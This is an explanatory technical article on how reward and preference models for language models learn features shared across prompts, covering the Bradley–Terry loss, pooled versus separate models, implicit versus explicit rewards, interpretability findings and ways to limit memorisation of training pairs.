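# How reward and preference models learn features shared across prompts

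## Reward models, preference pairs and what pooling means

A reward model is a neural network that takes in a prompt and a response and outputs a single number that predicts how much people would like that response to that prompt. Some papers call it a preference model. Chatbot developers train reward models because nobody can write a formula for a good summary or a tactful reply, but most people can say which of two replies they prefer.

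The simplest use of the number is best-of-N sampling. A language model writes several responses to one prompt, the reward model scores them all, and the developer keeps the top scorer. The language model itself stays as it was. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) it changes: the score serves as a reward, and a training algorithm shifts the language model's weights towards responses that score higher. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained a model to summarise Reddit posts in this way, with the reward

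$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}$$

Here x is the post, y the summary and r(x,y) the reward model's score. The fraction compares the summary's probability under the model in training, π, with its probability under the starting version, π₀, so the second term penalises drift from the starting version, and β sets the size of the penalty. The penalty matters because when the team let the summariser drift further, labellers at first liked its summaries more, then less, and in the end the reward model tended to give higher scores to the summaries people liked less.

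Both uses apply the reward model to text that nobody has judged. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) used at most 60,000 labelled samples, then ran reinforcement learning on two million responses. A reward model is useful only if what it learned from the labelled prompts carries over to all the others.

### Preference pairs

The usual unit of training data is the preference pair, which is one prompt with two responses, one of them marked as preferred. Many projects collect these pairs directly. Stiennon and colleagues, for example, sent labellers pairs of summaries and asked for the better one. Others get several comparisons from one prompt. Ziegler and colleagues asked labellers to pick the best of four responses, so that reading the prompt once produced more than one comparison. In *Training language models to follow instructions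 with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) had labellers rank between four and nine responses, and a ranking of nine gives 36 pairs.

Ziegler and colleagues tried asking labellers for a mark out of ten, but two good labellers would use the scale differently, and the marks drifted as labellers got used to the language model's changing output. Comparisons avoid most of these problems, though they are still noisy. When choosing the best of four outputs, Ziegler and colleagues agreed with one another only about 60% of the time, against 25% for random picks. Researchers on the Stiennon project agreed 73% of the time when choosing between two summaries.

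These labels can be biased as well as noisy. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a labeller can reward a confident tone in a wrong answer. In the 2019 experiments, labellers strongly favoured summaries that copied whole sentences from the source, even over summaries that people had written, perhaps because copied sentences are quick to check. A reward model fits the choices labellers made, even when those choices differ from what their instructions asked for.

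Language models have since taken over much of the labelling. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on 26 million pairs from more than 40 public sources. Human annotators took part only in a first stage of roughly a million pairs. After that, language models and an earlier reward model did the labelling and filtering.

### The Bradley–Terry loss

To turn choices into scores, nearly everyone uses a statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It gives every response a hidden strength and treats a person's choice as a noisy reading of the difference. Write y⁺ for the preferred response and y⁻ for the other. The predicted probability of the choice that the labeller made is

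$$P(y^+ \succ y^- \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

and the training loss on the pair is the negative logarithm of that probability:

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big)$$

The difference inside the brackets is the reward gap. Suppose the prompt asks why leaves turn red in autumn, and the reward model gives 2.0 to the explanation the labeller preferred and 1.0 to the other. The gap is 1, and σ(1) = 1/(1 + 0.368) = 0.731, a predicted preference of 73%. The loss is −log 0.731, about 0.31. Other gaps give:

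| Reward gap | Predicted probability of the labeller's choice | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 27% | 1.31 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.31 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.05 |

Training adjusts the weights to lower the average loss over all pairs. The loss never reaches zero, so training keeps widening gaps that already have the right sign, but less strongly. The magnitude of the loss gradient with respect to a gap is one minus the predicted probability, so it is 0.27 at a gap of 1 and 0.73 at a gap of −1.

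Scores of 102 and 101 give the same loss as scores of 2 and 1. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that only differences matter, so adding a constant to every score changes no prediction. The constant can even differ from prompt to prompt (a prompt offset), because each pair stays within one prompt. Developers therefore set the zero point themselves after training. Stiennon and colleagues shifted the scores so that the human-written summaries in their dataset averaged zero. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the procedure as logistic regression on reward differences and concludes that the raw score is a poor absolute measure of quality. The usual check is held-out accuracy, the share of unseen pairs on which the preferred response gets the higher score.

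### The network

Nobody trains a reward model from nothing. The starting point is a pretrained language model, which has already learned a good deal about text by predicting the next word. It takes in the prompt followed by the response and computes a long vector at each position. The vector at the last position, which has had access to everything before it, is the hidden representation h(x,y). A new linear layer, random at first, turns it into the score:

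$$r(x,y) = w \cdot h(x,y) + b$$

The new part is tiny. Ziegler and colleagues used a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 with a vector of 1,280 numbers, so w also had 1,280 entries.

Subtracting one score from another cancels b and leaves a reward gap of w · (h(x,y⁺) − h(x,y⁻)). The same w applies to every prompt. If the network computes "this response answers the question" the same way for questions about leaves and questions about tax, and the result moves h in the same direction for both, then the credit it learns to give on leaf questions carries over to tax questions. A shared feature is a property that the network computes the same way on many prompts and uses in scoring. The architecture doesn't guarantee that training will find one, since h can just as well encode response length or the identity of a single prompt.

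Besides these scalar models, Wu's survey *Sailing by the Stars* (2025) describes generative reward models, which write a critique, and hybrids, which produce both a critique and a number. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), which describes a production system for chat characters, pairs a scalar model with another that takes both responses at once and classifies which is better. Only the scalar scores guide the reinforcement learning. Generative models have gained ground, but scalar models still perform well. Using only the Bradley–Terry loss, Liu and colleagues reported that their 8-billion-parameter Skywork model beat every existing open reward model on all seven benchmarks they ran. *Beyond Length Scaling* (2026), which proposes a generative model, still uses an older scalar model from the same series as a baseline.

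### Tasks, separate models and pooled models

A task here is a set of prompts whose responses people judge by one standard. Two tasks can therefore share the same prompts if their standards differ. Ziegler and colleagues had two tasks in which a language model continued an excerpt from the same collection of books. Labellers chose the most positive and happy continuation for one task, and for the other the most vividly descriptive, counting only physical details. A cheerful continuation with no physical details could win under the first set of instructions and lose under the second. A single reward model trained on both sets of labels would receive opposite judgments of the same text, with nothing in its input to tell the two tasks apart.

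Separate models avoid the clash because each task gets its own reward model, trained only or mainly on that task's pairs. A pooled model is one reward model trained on pairs from several tasks together.

Some pooling is unavoidable. The Reddit summariser's reward model had only one task, but the dataset behind it held 123,169 posts on many subjects, and one set of weights had to score summaries of any of them. A separate reward model for each post would have only a handful of comparisons to learn from and would be useless on other posts. A developer can pool further by training one network, with one final layer, on summaries, code and refusals.

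A shared network with several final layers falls between full pooling and full separation: each task k has its own vector w_k, but all tasks use the same h. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) describes an open model that comes close to this design. The model scores qualities such as helpfulness, correctness and verbosity separately, and a small gating network combines the scores with weights that depend on the prompt. Its outputs represent qualities rather than tasks, but the gate can weight verbosity differently for a coding question than for a chat.

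Sharing a network between two tasks can fail when one has much less data than the other. Ziegler and colleagues tried several times to use one network as both the reward model and the language model in training, with a separate output for each, but could not get it to work. The reward model had 60,000 samples and the language model had two million. Keeping the reward model up to standard meant going over its samples many times, which made it overfit.

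### From one model per task to general-purpose models

The 2019 experiments covered four tasks: the two kinds of continuation, summaries of news articles and summaries of Reddit posts. Each task had its own instructions and labels, which implies that each had its own reward model. About 5,000 comparisons were enough for the continuation tasks, while the summary tasks used up to 60,000. A year later, Stiennon and colleagues focused on Reddit summaries and worked much more carefully, using nearly 65,000 comparisons. They noted in closing that training to predict feedback across many tasks might make better use of the data.

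Ouyang and colleagues did roughly that for InstructGPT, the OpenAI model that preceded ChatGPT. They trained one reward model on 33,000 prompts, most of them from customers. Labellers found that 45.6% of the customer prompts asked for a piece of writing, 12.4% were open questions, 11.2% asked for ideas and 4.2% asked for summaries, which were the 2020 model's only task.

This was probably feasible because the prompts were mostly instructions. Unlike an excerpt from a novel, an instruction such as "Write a short story about a bear" shows which standard applies. Helpfulness and harmlessness still conflicted when a user asked for something harmful, and the team prioritized helpfulness in the training labels. For Llama 2 in 2023, Meta instead trained two reward models, one for helpfulness and one for safety.

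Most open reward models are now general-purpose, and they differ largely in their mix of training data. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* lists several examples. An 8-billion-parameter Skywork model was trained on 80,000 pairs, while InternLM2-7B-Reward used more than 2.4 million, deliberately balanced between helpfulness and harmlessness. Eurus-RM-7B combined three datasets with a training objective aimed at reasoning. Open reward models are less varied than their number suggests. Liu and colleagues found that 16 of the top 20 models on RewardBench, a standard test set, shared a base model, directly or indirectly, or had trained on very similar data.

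Their own pipeline pools extensively. In the first stage, a language model wrote a guideline for each pair describing what a good response would look like, and the annotators judged the pair by it. The reward model receives only the conversation and the response, so it has to infer the right standard from the prompt 26 million times.

When a program can check the answer, as with a maths problem or code that has unit tests, developers can reward correctness directly, so some of this training is no longer part of the pool. Developers still use reward models for tasks where no such check exists. *RLBFF* (2025) reports that recent open-weight general-purpose models are trained with both kinds of reward.

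### Sharing a feature, memorising a prompt, ignoring the prompt

A falling training loss does not show what the model has learned. Suppose a Reddit user is nervous about a first date, plans to cycle to the beach and wants tips. A labeller prefers a summary of the post that includes the request for tips over one that leaves it out. The preferred summary is also longer and mentions the bicycles. The network can widen the gap between the two summaries' rewards by responding to any of these three differences.

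A reward model can learn to check whether a summary covers what the poster wanted, a feature shared across prompts because the same check works on posts about different topics. Stiennon and colleagues found good signs of this sort of learning. When they swapped the roles of the people in a summary, making it inaccurate while barely changing its words, their larger reward model scored the original higher 97.2% of the time. Some swapped summaries may look odd even without the post, so this figure could slightly overstate the model's ability to check a summary against a post. The same model, trained only on Reddit data, agreed with labellers on 66.5% of comparisons between summaries of news articles, while labellers agreed with each other on 66.9%.

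The network can instead memorise the pair by tying a high score to this post together with the word "cycling". The loss on the pair falls just as far, but nothing it learns carries over to the boiler example. Ouyang and colleagues saw overfitting when they shuffled the pairs from all their rankings into one dataset. Each response from a ranking of nine appeared in eight pairs, and the model overfitted after a single pass over the data.

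The network can also learn that longer summaries win. Length is a response-only feature, meaning it can be measured without looking at the prompt, so the network can apply it to every post, even where a longer summary isn't better. Accuracy on new prompts is a fairly reliable test for memorising but a weak one for length bias, because a model that scores by length will still do reasonably well if longer summaries also tend to win in the held-out pairs. Stiennon and colleagues detected the bias with purpose-made pairs, in which a labeller had improved a summary with a small edit. When the edit also shortened the summary, human judges preferred the improved version 76.4% of the time, but the reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time.

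## How training on one prompt changes scores on another

Training a reward model on one preference pair about autumn leaves will also slightly change its scores for answers about tax. When the hidden representations stay fixed and only the final layer learns, a short calculation gives the size and direction of that change. This is a simplification, since most developers train the whole network, but it explains a good deal about which preferences carry over to new prompts.

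### One step of training

Leave out the constant b, so that the score is r(x,y) = w · h(x,y), and write d for the difference between the two hidden representations in the training pair:

$$d = h(x,y^+) - h(x,y^-)$$

The reward gap is then w · d, and the gradient of the Bradley–Terry loss with respect to w is −σ(−w · d) d. Gradient descent subtracts η times the gradient, where η is the learning rate, so one step changes w to

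$$w + \eta\,\sigma(-w\cdot d)\,d$$

Now take any response y′ to any other prompt x′. Its hidden representation is the same as before, so only the change in w matters, and its score changes by

$$\Delta r(x',y') = \eta\;\sigma(-w\cdot d)\;\; h(x',y')\cdot\big(h(x,y^+)-h(x,y^-)\big)$$

The change in score is proportional to the learning rate. The factor σ(−w · d) is one minus the predicted probability of the labeller's choice, so a pair that the model already ranks correctly by a wide margin barely changes any score. The sign of the inner product determines whether the score of y′ rises or falls. It rises when h(x′,y′) has a larger inner product with the features of the preferred response than with those of the rejected one, and falls when it has a smaller one. If h(x′,y′) is orthogonal to the difference between them, training on this pair doesn't change the score of y′.

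Razin, Lin and colleagues derive the same formula in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) and point out that the words of a response matter only through h. Two answers with no words in common can therefore still raise each other's scores if the network represents them similarly.

We usually care whether the model ranks two responses to x′ correctly. If their hidden representations differ by d′, the step changes their reward gap by η σ(−w · d) d′ · d. Anything h encodes equally for two responses to the same prompt cancels in their difference, including information about the topic alone. Training on a leaf pair therefore helps the model rank a tax pair when the two differences, each taken as better minus worse, have a positive inner product.

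### A worked example

Suppose h holds only two numbers: how well the response answers the question and how long it is. Training starts with w = (0, 0) and η = 1. In the leaf pair, the preferred explanation answers the question better and is also longer, so d = (1, 1). The gap is zero, σ(0) is 0.5, and the step gives w = (0.5, 0.5). Nothing in the pair shows which difference the labeller cared about, so both get equal weight.

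A reward model with weights of 0.5 on both answer quality and length misranks a new pair in which the preferred response is one unit better at answering the question but two units shorter. The difference in features is (1, −2), so the score gap is 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, and the model ranks the worse response first.

The next training pair is from the tax prompt. Its preferred answer is better and shorter, so d = (1, −1). The current gap is 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, so the step adds 0.5 × (1, −1) and w becomes (1, 0). The gap on the new pair is now 1, which gives a predicted preference of 73% for the right response. The weight on answering the question grew in both steps because the preferred response did this better in both the leaf and tax pairs. The weight on length returned to zero because the preferred response was longer in the leaf pair and shorter in the tax pair.

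More data doesn't help by itself. If the tax pair had also been (1, 1), w would have moved to about (0.77, 0.77), and the gap on the new pair would have been −0.77. Every further pair of the same kind would push the gap further below zero.

Real datasets tend to fall in between. Suppose nine pairs in ten are (1, 1), one in ten is (1, −1), and each step uses the average gradient over all of them. The first step gives w = (0.5, 0.4), which misjudges the new pair. Later, the common pairs contribute little because the model gets them right by a wide margin, while the rare pairs still have small gaps and large gradients. The length weight levels off near 1.1 and the other weight keeps growing, but the model doesn't judge the new pair correctly until the sixteenth step. A minority of counterexamples can therefore be enough to correct the model's judgement of the new pair, if the labels are clean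 and training runs long enough. Neither condition is safe to assume for human preference data, where labellers often disagree and reward models can overfit after a single pass.

### Explicit and implicit reward models

A language model can also act as a reward model without any added layer. Its reward for a response is

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

where π is the model in training, π_ref is usually its starting version and β is a constant. This is the reward behind direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Razin and colleagues call it an implicit reward model, and the kind with a final scoring layer an explicit one. Developers can train both from the same language model, on the same pairs and with the same loss. Earlier comparisons had found that implicit models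 usually generalise worse, and nobody had a good account of why.

The difference is clearest for one-word responses. A language model has a separate vector for every token (a word or piece of a word), and the log-probability of a token is the inner product of its vector with h(x), minus a normalising term that is the same for all tokens. This term cancels from the reward gap, so if h is fixed, training on a preference pair changes only two vectors, those of the preferred and rejected words. The vector for a synonym of the preferred word does not change.

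Razin and colleagues prove that in this setting an implicit model stays at 50% accuracy on any pair of words that never appeared in training, however long it trains. An explicit model uses one vector w for all words, and training gradually turns w towards the *max-margin* direction, which is the direction of the shortest vector that gives every training pair a gap of at least 1. That vector is (1, 0) for the leaf and tax pairs above but (0.5, 0.5) for the leaf pair alone, so an explicit model trained only on pairs like the leaf pair would never learn to rank the shorter, better response first.

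With longer responses, the change in an implicit reward is a sum over pairs of token positions, one in the training response and one in the new response. Each term multiplies an inner product of hidden representations by a coefficient. The coefficient is positive if the two tokens match. It is often negative if they differ but each would have been likely in the other's place, and a good paraphrase contains many such tokens. Training an implicit reward model to prefer one phrasing can therefore lower the reward of another phrasing with the same meaning.

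To test this, Razin and colleagues took prompts that ask a language model whether it agrees with a statement, and wrote four responses that agree (preferred) and four that disagree (rejected). They trained explicit and implicit reward models from four small language models. Both kinds were 100% accurate on new prompts when the responses kept their original wording. When the team paraphrased the responses, the explicit models remained 100% accurate, but the implicit models fell to about 2%, far below chance, because they usually ranked the rejected response higher.

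Their larger test used ordinary preference data and six language models of 1 to 8 billion parameters:

| Training data | Test pairs | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | Held-out chat | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| General chat | The same, paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| General chat | Maths and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Maths | Held-out maths | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Maths | Maths from another benchmark | 98.8% | 51.5% |
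| Maths | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The explicit models do better when the wording changes but the kind of task stays the same. They have no advantage when the task changes, and they do clearly worse going from chat to maths and code, which Razin and colleagues leave unexplained. The last row shows that after training on maths, the explicit models were nearly perfect on maths but no better than chance elsewhere, so whatever separated right solutions from wrong ones did not separate good chat replies from bad ones.

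One rival explanation for the gap is that an implicit model has to learn to write good responses as well as recognise them, which is harder. The team tested this on a graph problem where finding a solution is much harder than checking one. The implicit models never produced a correct solution, but they recognised correct solutions 99.3% of the time, slightly more often than the explicit models (98.0%).

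### When the whole network trains

If every weight can change, the score of another response moves by approximately

$$\Delta r(x',y') \approx \eta\,\sigma(-\text{gap})\;\nabla r(x',y')\cdot\big(\nabla r(x,y^+)-\nabla r(x,y^-)\big)$$

where ∇r is the gradient of the score with respect to all the weights. The part of ∇r that belongs to the final layer is just h, so the earlier formula survives as one part of the sum. The other parts depend on the network's architecture and are hard to interpret. Razin and colleagues trained whole networks in their experiments, though, and the results still came out much as the fixed-h analysis predicts.

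Training now also changes the representation h. The gradient pushes the preferred response's representation along w and the rejected response's in the opposite direction by changing weights that the network uses for every prompt. These changes can strengthen a feature that pretraining left weak, but they can also damage features. The risk of damage is probably greatest at the start of training, when w is random and the first updates are unrelated to response quality.

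*Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs* (Yang, Ding and colleagues, 2024) introduces a method called GRM to address this worry. GRM keeps the language model's original output layer alongside the new scoring layer, and adds a second loss that trains the shared hidden states to keep predicting text. The most reliable version of this loss raises the probability of the preferred response. The results below are for a 2-billion-parameter model. HHH-Alignment tests helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and MT-Bench contains human preferences between chat responses. Neither was part of the training data.

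| Method | Training pairs | Held-out pairs | HHH-Alignment | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen network | 40,000 | 63.9% | 68.6% | 68.2% |
| Frozen network | 400,000 | 63.8% | 66.4% | 69.5% |
| Whole network | 40,000 | 68.8% | 70.3% | 69.1% |
| Whole network | 400,000 | 72.1% | 73.4% | 71.2% |
| Whole network with text loss (GRM) | 40,000 | 71.5% | 78.7% | 73.0% |
| Whole network with text loss (GRM) | 400,000 | 73.2% | 79.8% | 73.4% |

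Ten times as much data barely improved the frozen network, so its features were the bottleneck and changing them was worthwhile. GRM with 40,000 pairs also beat ordinary training with 400,000 on both unseen datasets. But with 40,000 pairs, GRM's default version lowered the 2-billion-parameter model's accuracy on the reasoning part of RewardBench from 64.8% to 61.5%, while it raised a 7-billion-parameter model's RewardBench average from 68.2% to 78.4% with the same amount of data.

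An 8-billion-parameter GRM model also scored 87.0% on RewardBench, against 84.7% for FsfairX, a reward model with the same base model and training data. *Probing Preference Representations* (Huo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) later measured how well a simple classifier could read six qualities, such as harmlessness and correctness, from a reward model's hidden representation. A released GRM model and FsfairX were nearly tied, averaging 76.1% and 76.4% on the easier version of the test and 64.3% and 64.0% on the harder one, although this GRM release may differ from the model in the 2024 RewardBench comparison.

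The same classifiers offer some evidence that preference training can damage a feature. On helpfulness, accuracy was 74.5% for UltraRM, a 13-billion-parameter reward model, and 61.3% for a Llama 2 chat model of the same size. On harmlessness, in a test with only two possible answers, it was 54.5% for UltraRM and 78.1% for the chat model. Preference training may have strengthened the helpfulness feature and wiped out the harmlessness one, but the differences may have another cause, because Huo and colleagues are unclear about how they trained their baselines and UltraRM may have started from a different version of Llama 2.

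In May 2026, Le, Cao and colleagues tested the idea more directly in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*. Their method, ANCHOR, keeps a frozen copy of the pretrained model beside the one in training and penalises the squared distance between their final-layer hidden states on the response tokens. They used it in weak-to-strong training, in which a small reward model (here about 1 to 2 billion parameters) learns from the true labels and then labels the pairs for a larger one (8 billion). They then tested the large model on datasets that neither reward model had trained on.

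The Llama models trained on HelpSteer3, a set of helpfulness preferences, give the clearest comparison. The figures are percentage points by which the large model beat its small teacher:

| Method | HelpSteer3 (held out) | Anthropic Helpful | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1.71 | 1.46 | 4.80 |
| Early stopping | 2.47 | 3.80 | 6.26 |
| Keeping the weights near their starting values | 2.69 | 4.16 | 9.03 |
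| ANCHOR | 3.57 | 8.19 | 7.93 |

Every method that limited how much fine-tuning changed the model did better than ordinary training, which fits the view that fine-tuning on one dataset damages features that other datasets need. Too strong a limit also hurt, though. Le and colleagues tried three penalty strengths and the weakest worked best, so an even weaker one might have worked better.

The penalty can't supply features or preferences that were missing to begin with. ANCHOR was best or tied in 41 of 60 comparisons with three other methods, but a Qwen model trained on HelpSteer3 still scored 2.61 points below its teacher on Anthropic Helpful. On unseen datasets, ANCHOR models averaged 5.45 points below a ceiling set by models trained on true labels, and Le and colleagues attribute only 0.23 points of that to the weak labels. Most of the shortfall seems to come from simultaneous differences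 between the datasets in prompts, response styles and labelling rules. The team doesn't claim that drifting hidden states are the only cause.

### Looking for shared features inside trained models

Good accuracy on new prompts suggests that a reward model has shared features, but doesn't identify them. Linear classifiers like Huo and colleagues' can test for a particular quality. If a single classifier detects that quality across the test prompts, the network must encode it in a roughly consistent way, though the model may not use it to compute the score.

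Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, measured how much each component of a reward model contributes to its score. The hidden representation at the last position is the sum of what each layer has added to it, so w · h splits exactly into one contribution per component. Nadaf tested two 8-billion-parameter reward models on up to 200 pairs each for helpfulness, safety, correctness and verbosity. In the Skywork model, which produces a single score, the ten largest contributors overlapped by 82% to 100% between categories. The overlap was only 43% to 67% in ArmoRM, which combines 19 separate quality scores.

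This is weaker evidence than it may seem. When Nadaf swapped components' activity between the preferred and the rejected response, the components with the largest contributions often had little effect on the score. On one helpfulness pair in the Skywork model, the first two layers had the biggest effects, while the late layers with the largest contributions had almost none. Nadaf checked only one pair per category, but the problem is plausible because the last layers write out the score whatever the reasons for it. They would therefore rank among the largest contributors even if the model judged safety and correctness by unrelated features.

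Nadaf also extracted directions for six concepts from contrasting examples and added them to the Skywork model's hidden states. The score rose linearly with the amount added, by about one point per unit for agreement, 0.77 for confidence and 0.71 for hedging. Confidence and hedging are close to opposites, so their directions probably share some broader property of the example texts.

Sparse autoencoders give a finer view. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a hidden representation as a much longer list of features, only a few of which are active for any given text. Ideally each feature then stands for one recognisable thing. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, trained one on 50 million passages of ordinary text, using the middle layer of a Llama 3 model. They discarded the later layers, froze the encoder and trained the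 earlier layers and a linear scoring layer on 80,000 preference pairs. The score is then

$$r(x,y) = \sum_i w_i z_i$$

where z_i is the activity of feature i. This is the w · h of the worked example, with tens of thousands of features instead of two.

Several of these features recur across unrelated prompts. One feature with a positive weight was active on a chemistry calculation, a remark about reusing code and a proof that a sequence grows without bound. Another, with a negative weight, was active on text about stealing credit card details and on advice to delete the traces of a hack. GPT-4o wrote the feature descriptions, and some of them make the result look better than it is. For example, it labelled one feature "ethical considerations", but one of the three examples given for that feature is a stock offer to answer further questions.

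Changing a weight gives stronger evidence than reading examples. Zhang and colleagues picked the feature most strongly associated with preferred responses on safety prompts, multiplied its weight by a constant and rescored RewardBench 2, an updated version of RewardBench. Scores for good responses to safety prompts rose clearly, while other scores barely changed. A single weight therefore affected many prompts that the team hadn't used to choose it. The original pretraining also mattered. When the team replaced the encoder with a randomly initialised layer of the same size, the overall score on RewardBench 2 fell from 73.6 to 68.4.

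This model had the autoencoder built in, so ordinary reward models could work differently. *SAFER* (2025) applies a sparse autoencoder to an already trained reward model. It selects the features whose activity differs most between preferred and rejected responses in a safety dataset, then keeps those that GPT-4o rates as fully relevant to safety. These features correspond to large entries of d in the one-step formula. Training on such pairs would reinforce them most if their entries had the same sign across prompts.

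## How reward models memorise prompts and what limits it

A reward model can memorise its training pairs, as in the example of the word "cycling" and one Reddit post. When it does, its accuracy on those pairs keeps rising while its accuracy on unseen prompts stalls or falls.

### Why longer training memorises more

Suppose a dataset has ten preference pairs, each from a different prompt, and in each pair one response answers the question better by one unit. Labellers preferred the better answer in eight pairs. In the other two they preferred the worse one, either by mistake or for a reason specific to the prompt. The hidden representation also holds a private feature for each pair, which differs by one unit within that pair and is zero everywhere else. Training changes only the final layer, whose weights start at zero, and each step follows the average gradient with a learning rate of 1.

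The first step raises the shared weight (on answering the question) to 0.3 and each private weight to 0.05. The shared weight moves further because all ten pairs act on it. The model now ranks eight of the ten pairs as labelled, and these soon have wide gaps and small gradients. The two exceptions still have large gradients. No single value of the shared weight can fit both groups, but the private weights can, and from the 23rd step the model ranks all ten pairs as labelled.

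Training accuracy has risen from 80% to 100%. The private weights have no effect on new prompts, so accuracy there is still 80% if labellers make exceptions at the same rate. The loss on new pairs eventually rises. It is lowest, at 0.50, when the shared weight is 1.39 and the model predicts the better answer with 80% probability. Once the private weights fit the exceptions, the exceptions no longer keep the shared weight near 1.39. When it reaches 3, the model is 95% confident in choices that labellers make 80% of the time, and the loss on new pairs is 0.65.

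Private features in real networks are less clean than these. Changes that memorise one pair also shift the scores of other responses, so accuracy on new prompts can stop improving or even fall.

The simplest precaution is to stop training early. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues trained the reward model for a single epoch, or one pass over the data. More epochs quickly made its validation loss worse, while changing the learning rate by up to 50% made little difference. The language model's validation loss also got worse after one epoch of training on human-written answers, but they trained it for 16 because people preferred the results.

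### Ranking nine responses

Training for one epoch limits memorisation only if each text appears once in that epoch. When the InstructGPT team shuffled all its pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted because a ranking of nine responses could produce eight separate updates on each response and 36 on the prompt within a single epoch.

Repetition also makes memorising easier. A model needs only nine scores, one per response, to memorise the 36 pairs from one ranking, whereas for 36 unrelated pairs it needs something specific to each. The ranked pairs also contain less information. Nine responses have 362,880 possible orders, so a full ranking contains about as much information as 18.5 yes-or-no answers, rather than 36.

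The team's remedy was to keep all of a prompt's pairs together and average their losses. For one prompt with K ranked responses, the loss is

$$L(x) = -\frac{1}{\binom{K}{2}} \sum_{y_i \succ y_j} \log \sigma\big(r(x,y_i) - r(x,y_j)\big)$$

where the sum runs over all pairs in which the labeller ranked y_i above y_j. The network scores each of the nine responses once, and the 36 gaps come from those nine numbers. If all the scores start out equal, the gradient pushes each one in proportion to the response's wins minus its losses. The top response gets a push of 8/72, the middle one gets none and the bottom one gets −8/72. Each response then contributes to one update per epoch instead of eight.

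A batch held 64 prompts, and therefore up to 64 × 36 = 2,304 comparisons. With 33,000 prompts, the training run took only about 520 updates. Ouyang and colleagues report much better validation accuracy and loss, but don't say by how much. The change both ended the repeat visits and reduced the total influence of each prompt, because 36 pairs now shared one update. Their result doesn't show how much each of these effects contributed to the improvement.

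Lambert describes this grouping as the usual practice when prompts have several comparisons, and adds that the averaging also keeps prompts with more responses from counting more. A prompt with nine responses produces 36 pairs, so without averaging it would count six times as much as a prompt with four responses, which produces six.

A prompt can have too many responses to fit in one batch. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), who built a Chinese preference dataset and test set in *CHEEMS*, kept all the responses to a prompt in one batch where possible and moved any excess to later batches. Training then skipped some comparisons between responses in different batches, but no response appeared in more than one batch.

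### Pairs that follow from other pairs

Another option is to discard some of the pairs. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, a study of how scientists judge research ideas written by language models. They sent each scientist five hypotheses addressing the question of that scientist's own recent preprint. The 6,749 scientists who took part rated the hypotheses from 1 to 9 on qualities that included novelty, feasibility and probability of being true. The team converted each scientist's ratings into preference pairs and trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on them.

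Ranking five hypotheses gives ten pairs. Four of these are neighbours in the ranking, and the other six can be inferred from those four. For example, if a scientist rated A above B and B above C, then A is above C. When Bao and colleagues included the inferable pairs, accuracy was about 90% on the training data and below 60% on the test data. They kept only the four neighbouring pairs.

If a ranking puts A above B and B above C, the pair of A and C adds no information about the order. A reward model that gives each response a single score can't treat that pair separately, because its gap between A and C is the gap between A and B plus the gap between B and C. If it ranks both neighbouring pairs correctly, it also ranks A above C. Including the third pair mostly means training on A and C again.

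However, the improvement on unseen pairs may have been small. With only neighbouring pairs, the same Qwen model levelled off at about 61% test accuracy in the runs the team used to choose a base model. The test also left out inferable pairs, which made it harder because neighbours in a ranking tend to have similar ratings. A tuned model for biology later reached 69% on novelty, 62% on feasibility and 67% on probability. The clearest effect of dropping the inferable pairs was that the gap between training and test accuracy, which had been at least 30 points, became small.

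InstructGPT used a different remedy, keeping its inferable pairs and grouping them. Discarding them is simpler, but it removes the comparisons between the best and worst responses, where the difference in quality is easiest to see. The two projects differ too much in data and models to show which remedy works better.

### More prompts or more comparisons per prompt

A developer who can pay for 36,000 comparisons could collect one on each of 36,000 prompts, or 36 on each of 1,000. Survey statisticians have a formula for a similar choice, between interviewing many households and interviewing many people in each. If observations from the same group have correlation ρ, then m of them are worth

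$$\frac{m}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With ρ = 0.2, which is only an illustration, 36 comparisons on one prompt are worth 4.5 comparisons on separate prompts. The 1,000 prompts would then provide the equivalent of 4,500 independent comparisons, against 36,000 for the other plan. For a fixed number of comparisons, the formula favours more prompts whenever ρ is above zero.

Labellers' time is usually the real constraint, though, and they have to read each prompt before they can compare anything. If reading a prompt takes as long as making c comparisons, the best number of comparisons per prompt is

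$$m^* = \sqrt{\frac{c\,(1-\rho)}{\rho}}$$

which is about 3.5 for c = 3 and ρ = 0.2. Long documents push the number up. So does ranking, because a labeller can sort nine responses with about 20 comparisons and the other 16 or so follow for free.

The formula also counts every comparison as equally informative, so it understates the value of varied responses to one prompt. If the better answer is longer in one comparison and shorter in another, the two together separate quality from length, as the leaf and tax pairs did earlier. A reward model used for best-of-N sampling also has to rank many responses to the same prompt, so it needs some training in telling similar responses apart.

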